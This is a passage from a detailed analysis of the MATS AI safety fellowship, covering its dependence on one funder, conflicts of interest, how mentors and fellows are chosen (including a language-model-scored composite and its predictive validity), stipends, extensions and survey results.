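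Spending in 2024 gives another estimate of the cost per fellow. MATS Research and BERI together spent $4.6 million, and adding half of AI Safety Support's $2.4 million award for two cohorts brings the total to $5.8 million. Cohorts had reached 60 fellows by 2023 and 100 by 2025, so the two that ran in 2024 may have had 120 to 150 fellows in total. The average would then be between $39,000 and $48,000, compared with the $24,400 MATS was quoting at the time for an additional fellow in the summer. Part of the gap comes from work beyond the main programme. The tax return lists 46 per cent of programme spending under general programmes and events for alumni, which may include fellows on extensions.

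The marginal cost is the right figure for someone deciding whether to add a little to a well-funded cohort, provided that MATS has a mentor with time for another fellow. Small donors can fund a place for $40,800 only because the funder has already paid for staff and recruitment. The extra fellow would probably be the applicant who would otherwise have just missed a place, and so may be less promising than the typical fellow, though Kidd argued in 2024 that the applicants were strong enough to justify more places. The average cost, including extensions, is the right figure for judging whether the whole programme is worth its money.

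### Relying on one donor

At the end of 2024, MATS had little protection against a late or missing grant. It held $3.4 million, but donors had restricted $2.9 million to particular purposes. The remaining $438,643 would have covered less than two months at that year's spending rate. General support has since given MATS far more unrestricted money, though its costs have also grown.

MATS at one point had an Open Philanthropy grant that covered 12 months of running costs but not another cohort. While raising money for summer 2024, Kidd wrote on Manifund that he expected, for the second time in a row, to raise less than the ideal programme needed, and that he hoped to announce more mentors as funding came in. He later reported that the cohort was fully funded. Open Philanthropy's decisions in that period affected how many mentors MATS could invite, as well as how many fellows it could take.

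Other donors could not soon replace the funder. Excluding BERI, they gave $706,365 in 2024 and $429,694 in 2025, while the funder's payments rose fivefold. The entire fall came from Founders Pledge not giving again, so it is weak evidence that the large grants discouraged smaller ones. Donors' own explanations are better evidence. Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor, wrote on Manifund that he was making only a token donation because MATS was a large funding opportunity, badly suited to that round of small gifts. Another donor gave similar reasons. If many people think this way, a programme with one large donor will find it hard to attract small ones, even when it wants them.

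Concentration of this kind hardly shows in the public support test that American tax law applies to charities. A public charity normally has to show that enough of its support comes from the public. A private donor's gifts count only up to 2 per cent of the charity's total support, but gifts from most other public charities count in full. Open Philanthropy's 2024 payments reached MATS through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a public charity, so MATS's return reports 93 per cent public support. The return excludes $457,832, which is exactly Founders Pledge's $584,000 less the 2 per cent allowance. The $4.6 million that Good Ventures sent directly in 2025 would probably be limited in much the same way, so the route of a payment affects how much of it counts as public support. New charities have five years before they must pass the test.

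A donor that supplies over nine-tenths of a charity's income can also influence it without attaching conditions to its grants. MATS's staff know which organisation must approve the next budget, and they might favour subjects it likes or hesitate over a stream critical of its views. Kidd has argued that money from diverse sources lets MATS run larger programmes "with further research diversity". Such influence would be hard to detect from outside, because MATS and the funder agree about so much that MATS may have made the same decisions without it. For example, the stream for junior grantmakers gives the funder help from trainees whose places it largely pays for, but a fellowship for people who want to work in AI safety also has good reason to include grantmaking.

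### Funder staff as mentors

The funder's staff and the programme work most closely together in that stream. Its four mentors, Jake Mendel, Max Nadeau, Ben Bateman and Lucas Le Merlus Schmuck, are all on the technical AI safety team. According to MATS, their fellows have about as much freedom as a new grantmaker on the team. A fellow could therefore help assess a proposal from a MATS mentor, from someone in the same cohort, or from an organisation that competes with MATS for money and applicants.

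The funder requires its grant investigators to list relationships that could create a conflict of interest and to update the list at least once a year. According to Coefficient Giving, the list covers family, close friends, former employers and "professional mentors/mentees" who might overlap with the investigator's grants. The rule would apply directly if a former fellow applied to Nadeau or Mendel for a grant. It works less well for a conflict between institutions, such as when an officer who has mentored at MATS for several months and likes its staff is asked how much funding it deserves. MATS does not say whether fellows who investigate grants must keep such lists.

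MATS's own conflict-of-interest policy, as described in its 2024 return on Siviq, requires people with a financial interest in a transaction to disclose it to the board or a committee and leave the meeting while the board decides whether there is a conflict. If there is one, the board can look for an alternative. If it finds nothing better, it must judge whether the deal is fair and in the charity's interest. The board had three voting members in 2024, all classed as independent and unpaid. The policy is a normal safeguard against insiders profiting from a charity, such as a director renting it an office. It does little about a donor whose employees mentor fellows, because the donor gains no money from the arrangement.

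The same people often hold several roles in a field this small. Kidd, who runs MATS, also makes grants from a budget that Manifund gives him. He has given $5,000 to Cadenza Labs, a research group that MATS lists among the organisations its alumni founded. He is well placed to know whether the group deserves money, but he also has an interest in his alumni's success. Barring everyone with such a connection from grantmaking would exclude many of the people best able to judge the grants.

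The arrangement between MATS and the funder has some protections beyond disclosure. The general support came through capacity building, while the four mentors work on technical safety, so the mentors were not obviously the people who decided on it. The separation is incomplete because some earlier grants for the programme came under risks from advanced AI. Mentors at other organisations choose most of the fellows, which limits what the funder could gain by pressing MATS to favour someone. The funder's staff also learn how the programme works by mentoring in it. This partly makes up for the loss of the regular reviews that ended when the funder stopped paying cohort by cohort, although taking part makes the staff less detached judges of the programme.

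Open Philanthropy also has reason to avoid a sudden exit that scatters MATS's staff. It has spent over $40 million on the programme, wants more trained researchers, and would find it hard to build another programme of the same size. An abrupt end is therefore a smaller risk to MATS than a gradual reduction, a change in the funder's priorities, or a renewal that arrives too late for a cohort's recruitment.

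Coefficient Giving would like other donors to share the cost of the field. If it kept its general support for MATS at the current level, other donors would have to give about $11.8 million a year to bring its share of MATS's funding down to half. That is 27 times what they gave in 2025, excluding BERI.

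## How mentors are chosen and matched with fellows

MATS depends on its mentors as well as its main donor, but does not pay the mentors. Kidd calls mentors, rather than fellows, the programme's "main client". Mentors make the final choice of fellows, with help from MATS staff. Kidd thinks strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows. He says the best mentors will work only with the best applicants, and MATS cannot make them take anyone else.

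In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 20 mentors supervised 63 fellows. MATS reported afterward that the benefits mentors named most often were helping new researchers, gaining mentoring experience, advancing AI safety in general and advancing their own projects. The last may matter most to a researcher with more ideas than time, because MATS pays for the people who try the ideas out. A mentor can also watch a possible colleague work for about three months, which is better evidence than an interview.

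Mentoring takes time that few senior researchers have. In 2023 MATS wrote that mentors often had only one or two hours a week, over a twelve-week programme, to discuss the technical side of fellows' research with them. Mentors' employers also want them to supervise people. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a lack of senior researchers who can supervise junior ones was holding AI safety organisations back. MATS has an interest in that conclusion because it recruits mentors, but the hiring managers had little reason to exaggerate.

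### How expert ratings decide who mentors

MATS still turns many would-be mentors away. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, an average of 2.6 each, when MATS planned about 80 places. Many researchers were therefore willing to mentor, and the shortage Kidd describes is of researchers whom other experts rate highly.

MATS staff do not know every branch of AI safety well enough to judge mentor applicants themselves, so they choose expert advisers, whose ratings largely decide who mentors. The mentors then choose fellows, who often choose their own projects. MATS calls this a "chain of trust".

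For winter 2024–25, staff listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30 of them, and found 12 who had time. The advisers worked at AI safety nonprofits, on safety teams at frontier labs, at policy think tanks and at grantmakers. Mentor applicants had described their field, their research and mentoring experience, the projects they might supervise and the number of fellows they wanted. Advisers concentrated on applicants in their own areas, rated each out of ten, and could also suggest a number of fellows. Staff considered the advisers' confidence and any conflicts of interest. The median applicant was rated by four advisers, and all but one, who applied late, were rated by at least three.

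Staff then mostly went by the average rating. They generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more, and accepted some of those between 5 and 7, depending on whether MATS wanted more mentors in their field.

The middle band lets MATS correct for advisers' tastes. If most advisers think a line of research is unpromising, even its best researchers will get low averages. For neglected fields, staff paid particular attention to ratings from advisers who specialised in them.

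MATS set the number of places for each mentor based on the advisers' suggestions and ratings. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from research managers and former fellows, so a mentor who served fellows badly could lose places. Staff made some final adjustments for practical reasons. The median fellow in this cohort shared a mentor with two others, compared with one other in summer 2024. Larger groups let MATS place more fellows with its best-rated mentors, but each fellow may get less of the mentor's time.

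Staff chose the cut-offs of 5 and 7 partly to fill 80 places. With more money for fellows, MATS would have had to accept lower-rated mentors or give the existing ones larger groups, and it will face the same choice as it grows. Each cohort now has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, and some mentors share a stream. Three such cohorts a year would need 300 mentor places, so many mentors would have to serve more than once a year unless their number grows quickly.

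The ratings also affected which subjects fellows studied. Accepted mentors included a smaller share of interpretability researchers than the applicant pool did, and a larger share of researchers working on evaluations, or on oversight and control. After winter 2023–24, MATS had said it wanted interpretability to dominate less, and it had planned the advisory board at the same time. Interpretability applicants may have received lower ratings, staff may have wanted fewer of them, or both.

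When MATS described this process, it gave only general facts about the advisers, such as how many had worked at a frontier lab or a grantmaker. One reader objected that this gave outsiders almost no way to judge the panel, and asked for names. MATS replied that anonymity produced honest ratings. It compared the system to academic peer review, with MATS staff and their main funders as the editors whom readers have to trust. The reader answered that anonymous review is a recent practice in science and has a poor record. MATS later published the names of some advisers.

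Keeping individual ratings private seems reasonable in a small field, where giving a colleague a low score could have repercussions. Publishing the list of advisers would weaken that protection only slightly. It would also show which grantmakers were on the panel, and so how much funders influence the choice of mentors.

### From application to offer in summer 2026

The fullest account of how MATS chooses fellows is an unsigned website of 31 short analyses, generated on 10 May 2026 to help plan the autumn cohort. Attributing it to MATS (2026) is a fairly safe inference, because whoever produced it had the applications for five cohorts and mentors' ratings of fellows for four. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* also credits part of the work to someone named Sanyu, and MATS's staff page lists a Sanyu who runs the application process.

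The site's technical notes mention a file called CLAUDE.md, which normally holds instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, so a language model probably did some of the analysis. In several places the text doesn't match the site's tables, and it is safer to rely on the tables.

Pages for applicants confirm this outline. MATS told summer 2026 applicants that the first form would take one to two hours and was due by 18 January. Those who advanced would then face reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, depending on their streams, with decisions from mid-March. The page about the autumn cohort mentions a "centralized review period" before the streams do their own evaluations. Neither page mentions a language model, so that part of the account relies on the unsigned site.

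The figures below come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, except the number who accepted, which is from MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*.

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 40% |
| Tested, interviewed or ranked by a stream | 519 | 65% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 36% |
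| Received an offer | 126 | 67% |
| Accepted | 108 | 86% |

In the first stage, applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more tracks, such as empirical research, theory, or policy and strategy. A language model removed the roughly one in ten who clearly fell below a minimum standard. It also recommended applicants to particular streams, erring towards inclusion. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, streams almost never ranked applicants the model recommended against, but they ranked only about 3 per cent of those it recommended.

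In the second stage, a language model graded each applicant's materials against a rubric. For empirical research, the largest track, MATS used the model's composite score to decide who advanced. About 600 people advanced by score. MATS also let others through by exception, including 14 with high marks on a coding test, 14 trainees of Neel Nanda (who runs his own selection process), and 118 added to top up the pool.

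These exceptions help explain why 804 people reached the streams instead of 600. The analysis of matching uses a third figure, 1,059. The counts seem to be based on different definitions, such as the furthest stage an applicant reached or whether they had listed any streams.

In the third stage, applicants chose streams and ranked them by preference. The people running each stream reviewed its applicants, often with their own test or interview, and submitted a ranked list of applicants. MATS made offers to 126 of the 189 people on these lists and waitlisted the other 63.

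Of the 108 people who accepted an offer, 66 joined one of their top three streams, including 40 who joined their first choice. Another 18 joined a stream they had not ranked, often because they had not submitted a list. Among the other 90, 73 per cent got one of their top three choices. This is a good result, but it leaves out people who declined an offer, some of whom may have disliked their match.

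### The composite score

For empirical research, the composite is a weighted sum of grades:

composite = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance measures how closely an applicant's experience matches the streams they are interested in. It is 1.0 for direct, 0.85 for adjacent and 0.60 for distant experience. Composite scores run from 0 to 4, and the individual grades appear to use the same scale.

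One hypothetical applicant is a physicist with excellent research but little machine-learning experience. The model gives her 4 for research skills, 2 for machine-learning engineering, 3 for software engineering, 4 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. Her technical execution score is 0.50 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.20 × 4 = 2.7. If the model classifies her experience as distant, her research skills count as 4 × 0.60 = 2.4, and her composite is 0.50 × 2.4 + 0.35 × 2.7 + 0.15 × 3 = 2.60. Her composite is 3.10 if the model classifies the same experience as adjacent, and 3.40 if it classifies it as direct.

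The relevance grade can therefore change her score by up to 0.80, while raising her machine-learning engineering grade from 2 to the maximum of 4 would add only 0.35. In one popular stream, the six people who received offers had an average composite score of 2.87, and the 80 who were tested and rejected averaged 2.72. The judgement of how close physics is to AI safety would determine whether she scored clearly above or clearly below both groups.

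MATS writes in its call for applications that it welcomes talented people whom "traditional pipelines may overlook", and it does not require experience in machine learning. The relevance multiplier works against such people, although they can still score well in other ways. There is a sensible reason for the multiplier. Mentors have only a few hours a week, and a fellow who must first learn the basics may finish little in three months.

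### How well the score predicts streams' choices

MATS tested whether the score predicted which applicants the streams would rank. It used the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives an AUC of 0.82 for all 1,683 applicants to the empirical track. Among the 791 of them who went on to apply to streams, the AUC was 0.68, so a ranked applicant had a higher score than an unranked one in about two pairs out of three. The AUC was 0.71 across all 2,203 applicants, including those in tracks for which MATS did not design the composite.

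The figure of 0.82 is too high because the score largely determined which applicants the streams could rank. Almost everyone in the top fifth of scores reached the streams, compared with 16 per cent of the bottom fifth. The lower figure is fairer, though it may still be slightly too high if reviewers saw the scores and followed them.

MATS chose the weights by judgement. Its *Are the composite weights right?* fitted new weights to the rankings of 480 applicants with complete grades.

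| Skill | MATS's weight | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills, adjusted for relevance | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 0.175 | 0.00 |
| Software engineering | 0.105 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Soft skills | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The fitted weights raised the AUC only from 0.67 to 0.71, and some of that gain may come from testing them on the same applicants used to fit them. Weighting all five skills equally gave 0.68, about the same as MATS's own weights. The choice of weights therefore matters little, and MATS had no strong reason to change them. The zero weight for machine-learning engineering is odd for a programme where many fellows train and test models. The skill overlaps with software engineering and mathematics, so their weights may already capture its effect, or it may matter less to streams than MATS expected.

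Other tests added little. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that the most useful addition was one part of a research-taste test, which raised the AUC by 0.05, though the gain could have been chance. About 394 people took the optional test. Applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools scored well on it, but streams rarely ranked them. For policy and governance, MATS used a separate rubric and a writing test. MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* found that the writing test predicted almost nothing, with an AUC of 0.53 among 82 people.

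The composite predicts only moderately well partly because mentors' priorities differ between streams. In MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, interpretability streams put the most weight on mathematics, followed by research skills. Streams working on control and oversight favoured software engineering and soft skills, while soft skills counted against applicants to streams that test models for dangerous abilities. MATS found that correlations between individual streams' rankings and the composite ranged from +0.88 to −0.60. These extremes come from streams that ranked only five to eight people, so chance could account for much of the spread.

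### Whether to set a minimum score

The site recommends that MATS stop passing on applicants below about the 30th or 40th percentile of those who now reach the streams, on the grounds that streams almost never rank them. But according to the table in MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, streams ranked 19 per cent of the lowest tenth, 7 per cent of the next, 30 per cent of the third and 2 per cent of the fourth. A minimum at the 30th percentile would have excluded 32 of the 130 ranked applicants in the table, or about a quarter.

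The exceptions probably explain most of this. Streams ranked 8 of Nanda's 14 trainees (mostly through his own process), 5 of the 14 people who advanced on their coding scores, and about 13 of the 118 whom MATS added to top up the pool. They ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced in the normal way. A strict minimum might therefore do little harm to people who advance on their scores, as long as MATS still allows exceptions. MATS used them to find some people whom the composite had missed, and ending them to save reviewers' time would be a mistake.

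### How well selection predicts performance

The more important test of selection is whether it finds people who go on to do good work. MATS asks mentors to rate their fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. It has linked these ratings to application data for three cohorts, whose applicants took the same coding test from the company CodeSignal.

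MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* gives the coding test results. The last column comes from MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, which combined the coding score with education, experience and, for the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores.

| Cohort | AUC of coding test for admission | Correlation of coding test with mentors' ratings | Variance in ratings explained by application data |
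|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0, winter 2024–25 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 8% |
| 8.0, summer 2025 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 34% |
| 9.0, winter 2026 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 26% |

After winter 2023–24, MATS planned to screen more applicants for software engineering skill. The coding test then helped predict who got in, but fellows who scored well on it did not get better ratings from their mentors. The site calls this a paradox and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

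A statistical effect called restriction of range explains part of the paradox. Suppose that coding ability does help fellows. MATS mostly admits people with good coding scores, so the differences between fellows are small and other influences on a project easily hide them. The mentors' ratings would show a clearer link to coding ability if MATS had also admitted people with poor scores, but it has no ratings for people it rejected.

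If MATS selected on this score alone, and the relationship between score and performance were linear with even scatter, their correlation among fellows would be *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²). Here *r* is the correlation among all applicants, and *u* is the standard deviation of scores among fellows divided by that among all applicants. If *r* and *u* were both 0.5, the correlation among fellows would be 0.28. The score would then explain 25 per cent of the variance in performance among all applicants but only 8 per cent among fellows.

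Restriction of range doesn't seem to be enough to explain the coding test's poor results. The three correlations, weighted by cohort size, average about −0.09, and given sampling error the true value could be anywhere from about −0.23 to +0.06. If selection had halved the spread of scores, even the top of that range would imply a correlation of only 0.12 among all applicants. Restriction of range also can't turn a positive correlation negative by itself.

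Selecting applicants on several criteria can hide or reverse a real benefit from coding ability among the fellows. An applicant with a poor coding score needed some other strength to get in, such as a good publication record, so fellows who code less well may be stronger in other ways. The test may still help to keep out people who can't program, but on this evidence MATS has no reason to prefer one fellow to another because of a higher score.

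The share of variance that all the application data explain is also less certain than the table suggests. The site's summary gives "at most" about 25 per cent, but the site also reports a figure of 34. The lower figure may happen to be closer to the truth, because adding predictors raises the share explained even when they are worthless. The models appear to have used five predictors for cohort 7.0 and nine for the other two, with only 55 to 67 fellows in each cohort. The usual correction reduces the three results to about zero, 23 and 12 per cent.

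### What mentors' ratings measure

Mentors' ratings measure performance only roughly, which also lowers the figures. One overall impression accounted for 60 to 69 per cent of the variation across the four ratings, according to MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*. This is the halo effect, in which someone who thinks well of a person in general marks them highly on everything. Average ratings were between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in every cohort, which left little room to separate good fellows from very good ones. One MATS mentor described giving 7s and 8s to people they were excited about and hesitating to go higher. Other mentors may use the scale differently, and most mentors are rating people they chose themselves.

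An outside test gave a similarly weak result. Megastream, a stream that Anthropic and OpenAI ran jointly in summer 2026, set applicants a five-hour research-engineering task designed independently of MATS's rubric. In MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, the composite score had a correlation of only 0.05 with the results of the 87 people who finished the task. The coding test's correlation was slightly higher, at 0.15, but neither was clearly different from zero. The range of scores was severely restricted because everyone who took the task had already passed several rounds of selection.

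Other programmes have had the same difficulty. In *A Critical Disconnect*, Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues compared application data for emergency-medicine residents at five training programmes with later assessments, and found that the factors used to select doctors did not correlate with their performance as interns. Medical programmes have more applicants than MATS and have been selecting them for much longer.

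A student group's fellowship at Yale admitted about 15 of the 22 people interviewed in some rounds, so its fellows' scores should have varied more widely than in a more selective program, according to the discussion of *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores were not Predictive*. One reply was that applicants may already be alike, which would narrow the range of scores before anyone reads an application. That could also be true of MATS, since its applicants have usually decided that they want to work on AI safety.

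Applications probably help MATS more with ruling out weak candidates than with ranking strong ones. A fellow's success also depends on things no application can show, such as how well they get on with the mentor and whether the project turns out to be a good idea. If so, many applicants who narrowly missed a place would have done about as well as those who narrowly got one. Researchers could therefore estimate the programme's effect by comparing the two groups.

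### Central review and review by stream

Before the winter 2026 cohort, each stream reviewed its own applicants. MATS added some central review for that cohort and first used a fully central process for summer 2026, according to its *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*.

The number of applicants had grown from 878 for winter 2024–25 to about 2,200 for summer 2026, and mentors had the least time to read the applications. Reading each summer application once, for ten minutes, would take 367 hours, about as long as 15 to 30 mentors together would spend talking with their fellows about research over a whole programme. Under the old system, someone who applied to four streams also had their application read four times. Central scoring reduced the number of applicants that the streams had to consider from 2,203 to 804.

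The disadvantage is that a mistake in review now affects every stream. When streams reviewed applicants separately, someone misjudged by one reader might still impress another. A rubric that scores physicists too low excludes them from every stream, unless MATS makes an exception. The first screen probably does little harm because it rejects only a tenth of applicants. The composite removed 1,187 people from the summer 2026 pool, and few of them had a second chance.

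It isn't yet clear whether a language model judges applicants as well as people do. For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, scores from human reviewers explained 16 and 18 per cent of the variance in mentors' ratings. Counts of the skills that a language model found in the same applicants' materials explained 5 and 6 per cent. Together, the scores and counts explained 20 and 21 per cent. The comparison is unfair to the new system, because the full rubric turns these counts into grades, and MATS had not applied it to the older applications.

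Publication record was the most reliable predictor among the human judgements. It helped to predict both mentors' ratings and later papers in several cohorts, according to MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*. References from people at AI safety organisations predicted selection better than other types of reference, but added little to predictions of mentors' ratings. Preferring such references would help applicants who already know someone in the field and so least need MATS to introduce them to it.

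Applicants' use of AI has complicated the process. The site found that reviewers tended to mark down applications that a detection tool flagged as machine-written, though no clear rule prohibited them, and recommended that MATS state its policy openly. Detection tools make mistakes, and a candidate who used a language model to correct their English could lose marks for something nobody had told them to avoid.

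Mentors' average rating of fellows was 7.3 for winter 2024–25, 7.2 for summer 2025 and 7.5 for winter 2026, so partial central review brought no clear improvement. The ratings could easily fail to show an improvement, since mentors may judge fellows against what they have come to expect. MATS also kept the average steady while admitting more people, which may be an achievement. The summer 2026 fellows finished in August, and their mentors' ratings will be the first direct test of the composite.

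## What fellows do during the programme and the extension

Fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks doing full-time research. Most work in Berkeley, and the others work in London or, in exceptional cases, at home. MATS pays for their housing, meals and travel. About three-quarters then stay for a funded extension.

| Period | Length | Stipend | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 in total | $12,000 in total |
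| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month |
| Winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | up to $8,000 a month, or $16,000 for technical streams |
| Extension | 6–12 months | $7,680 a month | $8,000 a month |

These terms come from MATS's calls for applications, except the computing budget for extensions, which comes from its *Summer 2022* cohort page, where newer terms also appear. The extension stipend has to cover rent, so it may be worth less to a fellow than the winter stipend, which comes with free housing and meals. Computing budgets have grown fastest. A technical fellow who used the whole winter budget would spend about $43,000, more than the $40,800 that Kidd gave in late 2025 as the full cost of an additional fellow.

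In 2023, MATS asked alumni what stipend they would have accepted. The average answer was $2,160 a month, and 35 per cent would have come without one. MATS and AI Safety Support, which paid the stipends at the time, then cut the rate from $40 to $30 an hour, which freed enough money for about 18 more fellows. The survey could not reach people whom the old rate had already deterred. Calculated the same way, the winter 2027 stipend is back at $40 an hour.

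### The project and the mentor

Mentors differ in how much of a project they decide. In summer 2023, about a quarter of fellows told MATS they had complete control over their research direction. Another quarter picked a project from a list or took the one their mentor gave them, and the rest were somewhere in between.

Anthropic's stream in autumn 2026 begins with researchers pitching projects in a session, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. Fellows have about a week to try out the ideas before they submit their preferences. From the second week each fellow has a project, and the person who pitched it becomes the main mentor and makes the final call on important decisions. In a stream that builds cybersecurity tests, fellows are given a direction and choose the tactics themselves. One biosecurity mentor will consider almost any project in the field that looks useful and feasible, but warns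 applicants, "I will not debug code."

MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. At the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, two or three hours a week is not unusual. In winter 2023–24, fellows reported a median of two hours of communication a week and an average of three, so a few fellows got much more than the rest.

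### The research manager

Every fellow also has a research manager, a MATS employee who helps with the parts of the work that the mentor has no time for. *About my Job*, by a London manager named Cameron, describes the role in 2025. Cameron met each fellow for about 30 minutes a week and spent roughly another hour on follow-up, such as commenting on drafts, helping with job applications or sorting out reimbursements. Fellows could also use the weekly meeting to work out what to ask their mentors. Cameron found that a manager could often help by asking about priorities and doubts, even without understanding the research in depth. Cameron also found that too much encouragement early in a project could lead a fellow to run uninformative experiments.

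Another London manager wrote in *What I like about MATS and Research Management* that mentors and fellows discuss only research, by default for 30 minutes a week, while the manager deals with "literally everything else", from conflicts with colleagues to sleep. MATS tells fellows to expect an hour a week with their mentors. The manager's figure may be lower because London managers work largely with fellows on extensions, when mentors are less involved.

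Until late 2023, MATS offered fellows optional coaching and kept it confidential from mentors so that fellows could admit to problems without harming their prospects. This also meant that mentors did not hear about problems they could have solved. That autumn, MATS tried a different system with the fellows of Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher. Each week a staff member asked each fellow about their progress, obstacles, computing needs and feedback for Perez, then sent him a report. Perez said the reports gave him almost all the value of his individual meetings. MATS adopted the new system for the following winter.

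Fellows have less reason to confide in their manager under the new system, because the manager now reports to the person whose endorsement they need for an extension. Managers leave sensitive matters out of their notes, which reduces the problem only if fellows trust them to do so.

### Seminars and milestones

MATS also runs seminars, workshops and weekly sessions of short talks by fellows. It held 23 seminars in summer 2023 and, because attendance was low, cut the number to 12 the next winter. Fellows who rated the winter seminars gave them an average of 6.8 out of 10. A series of seven discussions on AI strategy, compulsory by default, was less popular. The median fellow went to four, and 57 per cent wanted fewer discussions.

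Fellows have two formal assignments, which MATS calls milestones. The first is a research plan, due about halfway through. In winter 2023–24 the plan had to describe a way in which AI could cause harm (20 points), explain how the research would help to prevent it (40 points) and set out the work (40 points). Ten alumni graded the plans, and the median score was 76. MATS modelled the assignment on applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports individual researchers, so that fellows could reuse their plans to apply for funding. At the start 69 per cent of fellows felt unconfident about writing a grant proposal, and by the end 82 per cent felt confident.

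The second milestone is a presentation at a closing symposium, which other AI safety researchers attend. Fellows used to give ten-minute talks and now present posters. The audience, which included the other fellows, gave the winter 2023–24 talks a generous average score of 86 out of 100.

### Who stays for the extension

Extensions begin about two weeks after the main programme. Fellows apply, and MATS says it decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the two milestones, in which the reviewers and the fellow do not know each other's identities.

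Extensions used to be subject to a check by outside funders. Under the rules in MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, fellows needed their own funding for the extension as well as approval from MATS, which usually deferred to the mentor. For winter 2023–24, 30 of the 42 fellows who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund received money. MATS treated these decisions as independent evidence of the quality of the research. It now arranges the funding itself, so the blind review has to replace that outside check. Mentors have an interest in keeping a fellow who is useful to them, though endorsing one also commits them to more months of supervision.

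| Cohort | Fellows | Applied | Accepted | Accepted, as a share of applicants | Accepted, as a share of the cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 33 | 25 | 76% | 42% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 50 | 36 | 72% | 57% |
| Recent cohorts | | | | about 80% | about 75% |

The acceptance rate has hardly changed, so most of the growth came from more fellows applying. If the two recent figures describe the same cohorts, about 90% of fellows now apply. Guaranteed funding probably explains much of this, since fellows no longer have to win a grant mid-programme. Extensions are also longer than the roughly four months offered in 2023 and 2024, which may have helped.

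Extensions cost more than the programme itself. At the rates in the table of terms, a six-month extension costs up to $94,000 per fellow and a twelve-month extension up to $188,000. If three-quarters of a 120-person cohort stayed for six months, their stipends alone would cost $4.1 million. Three such cohorts a year would need $12.4 million, more than the funder's general support for a year, so MATS must have other money for extensions or will soon need it.

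MATS published a detailed review of its April to July 2024 extension, which accepted 36 fellows from the winter cohort. Sixteen answered a survey near the end and 18 answered another about five months later. Fellows described the main programme as a time for finding a direction and the extension as a time for finishing experiments and writing them up. About 75 per cent published a paper, a blog post or code. MATS defines its 57 per cent figure in two ways, first as the share of those publications that a conference accepted and then as the share of all fellows who published a peer-reviewed paper. If the first definition is right, only about 43 per cent of fellows had a publication accepted by a conference.

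Research managers were more useful during the extension than in the main programme because mentors were less available. Some fellows felt isolated, and almost half of the group worked remotely. Some fellows also finished without a workable career plan, which MATS blamed partly on its own failure to prepare them for leaving.

### What fellows and mentors value

Most of the detailed ratings date from 2023 and early 2024. In summer 2023, when the cohort had 60 fellows, 61 per cent said that at least half the programme's value came from their mentor. The next winter MATS asked a different question, and 38 per cent of 61 respondents called mentorship the most valuable part. Half of the remaining respondents named other fellows. One fellow complained that meetings had shrunk to 20 or 30 minutes of reporting progress. Another said a mentor's advice had made the research far more valuable.

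That winter MATS also asked how large a grant people would have accepted in place of research management. The median was $3,000 among mentors and $1,000 among 56 fellows, though the published totals imply that only about 15 mentors answered. In both groups, the median respondent reported getting 10 per cent more done. Hypothetical prices are poor evidence, and a few people can distort them. When MATS asked about the earlier coaching, the median was $750 but the mean was $3,705, partly because one fellow answered $40,000.

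All the mentors who answered wanted a research manager again, and all but one wanted the same person. Most said they would probably not have found the time to do the manager's work themselves. They were less satisfied with the progress of their own research. Far fewer than expected said the programme had advanced their agenda, which MATS attributed to first-time mentors expecting too much of ten weeks.

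The later ratings are higher but less informative. In January 2026 MATS reported an average of 9.4 out of 10 for its latest programme, compared with 8.9 in summer 2023 and 9.2 the following winter, but did not say how many people had answered or what they valued. A survey of alumni in the third quarter of 2025 is more useful. MATS analysed 106 of the 123 responses. When alumni named how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor and 13 individual support from MATS staff. Research managers may therefore matter less to alumni in hindsight than the 2024 ratings suggested, although people may remember weekly meetings less well than a reference that got them a job. Alumni who were doing well were probably more likely to reply.

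### From a mentor's idea to a paper

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which MATS lists among its research output, addresses the problem that a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. This means researchers can't work out what the model is doing by looking at neurons one at a time. One possible reason is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction across many neurons.

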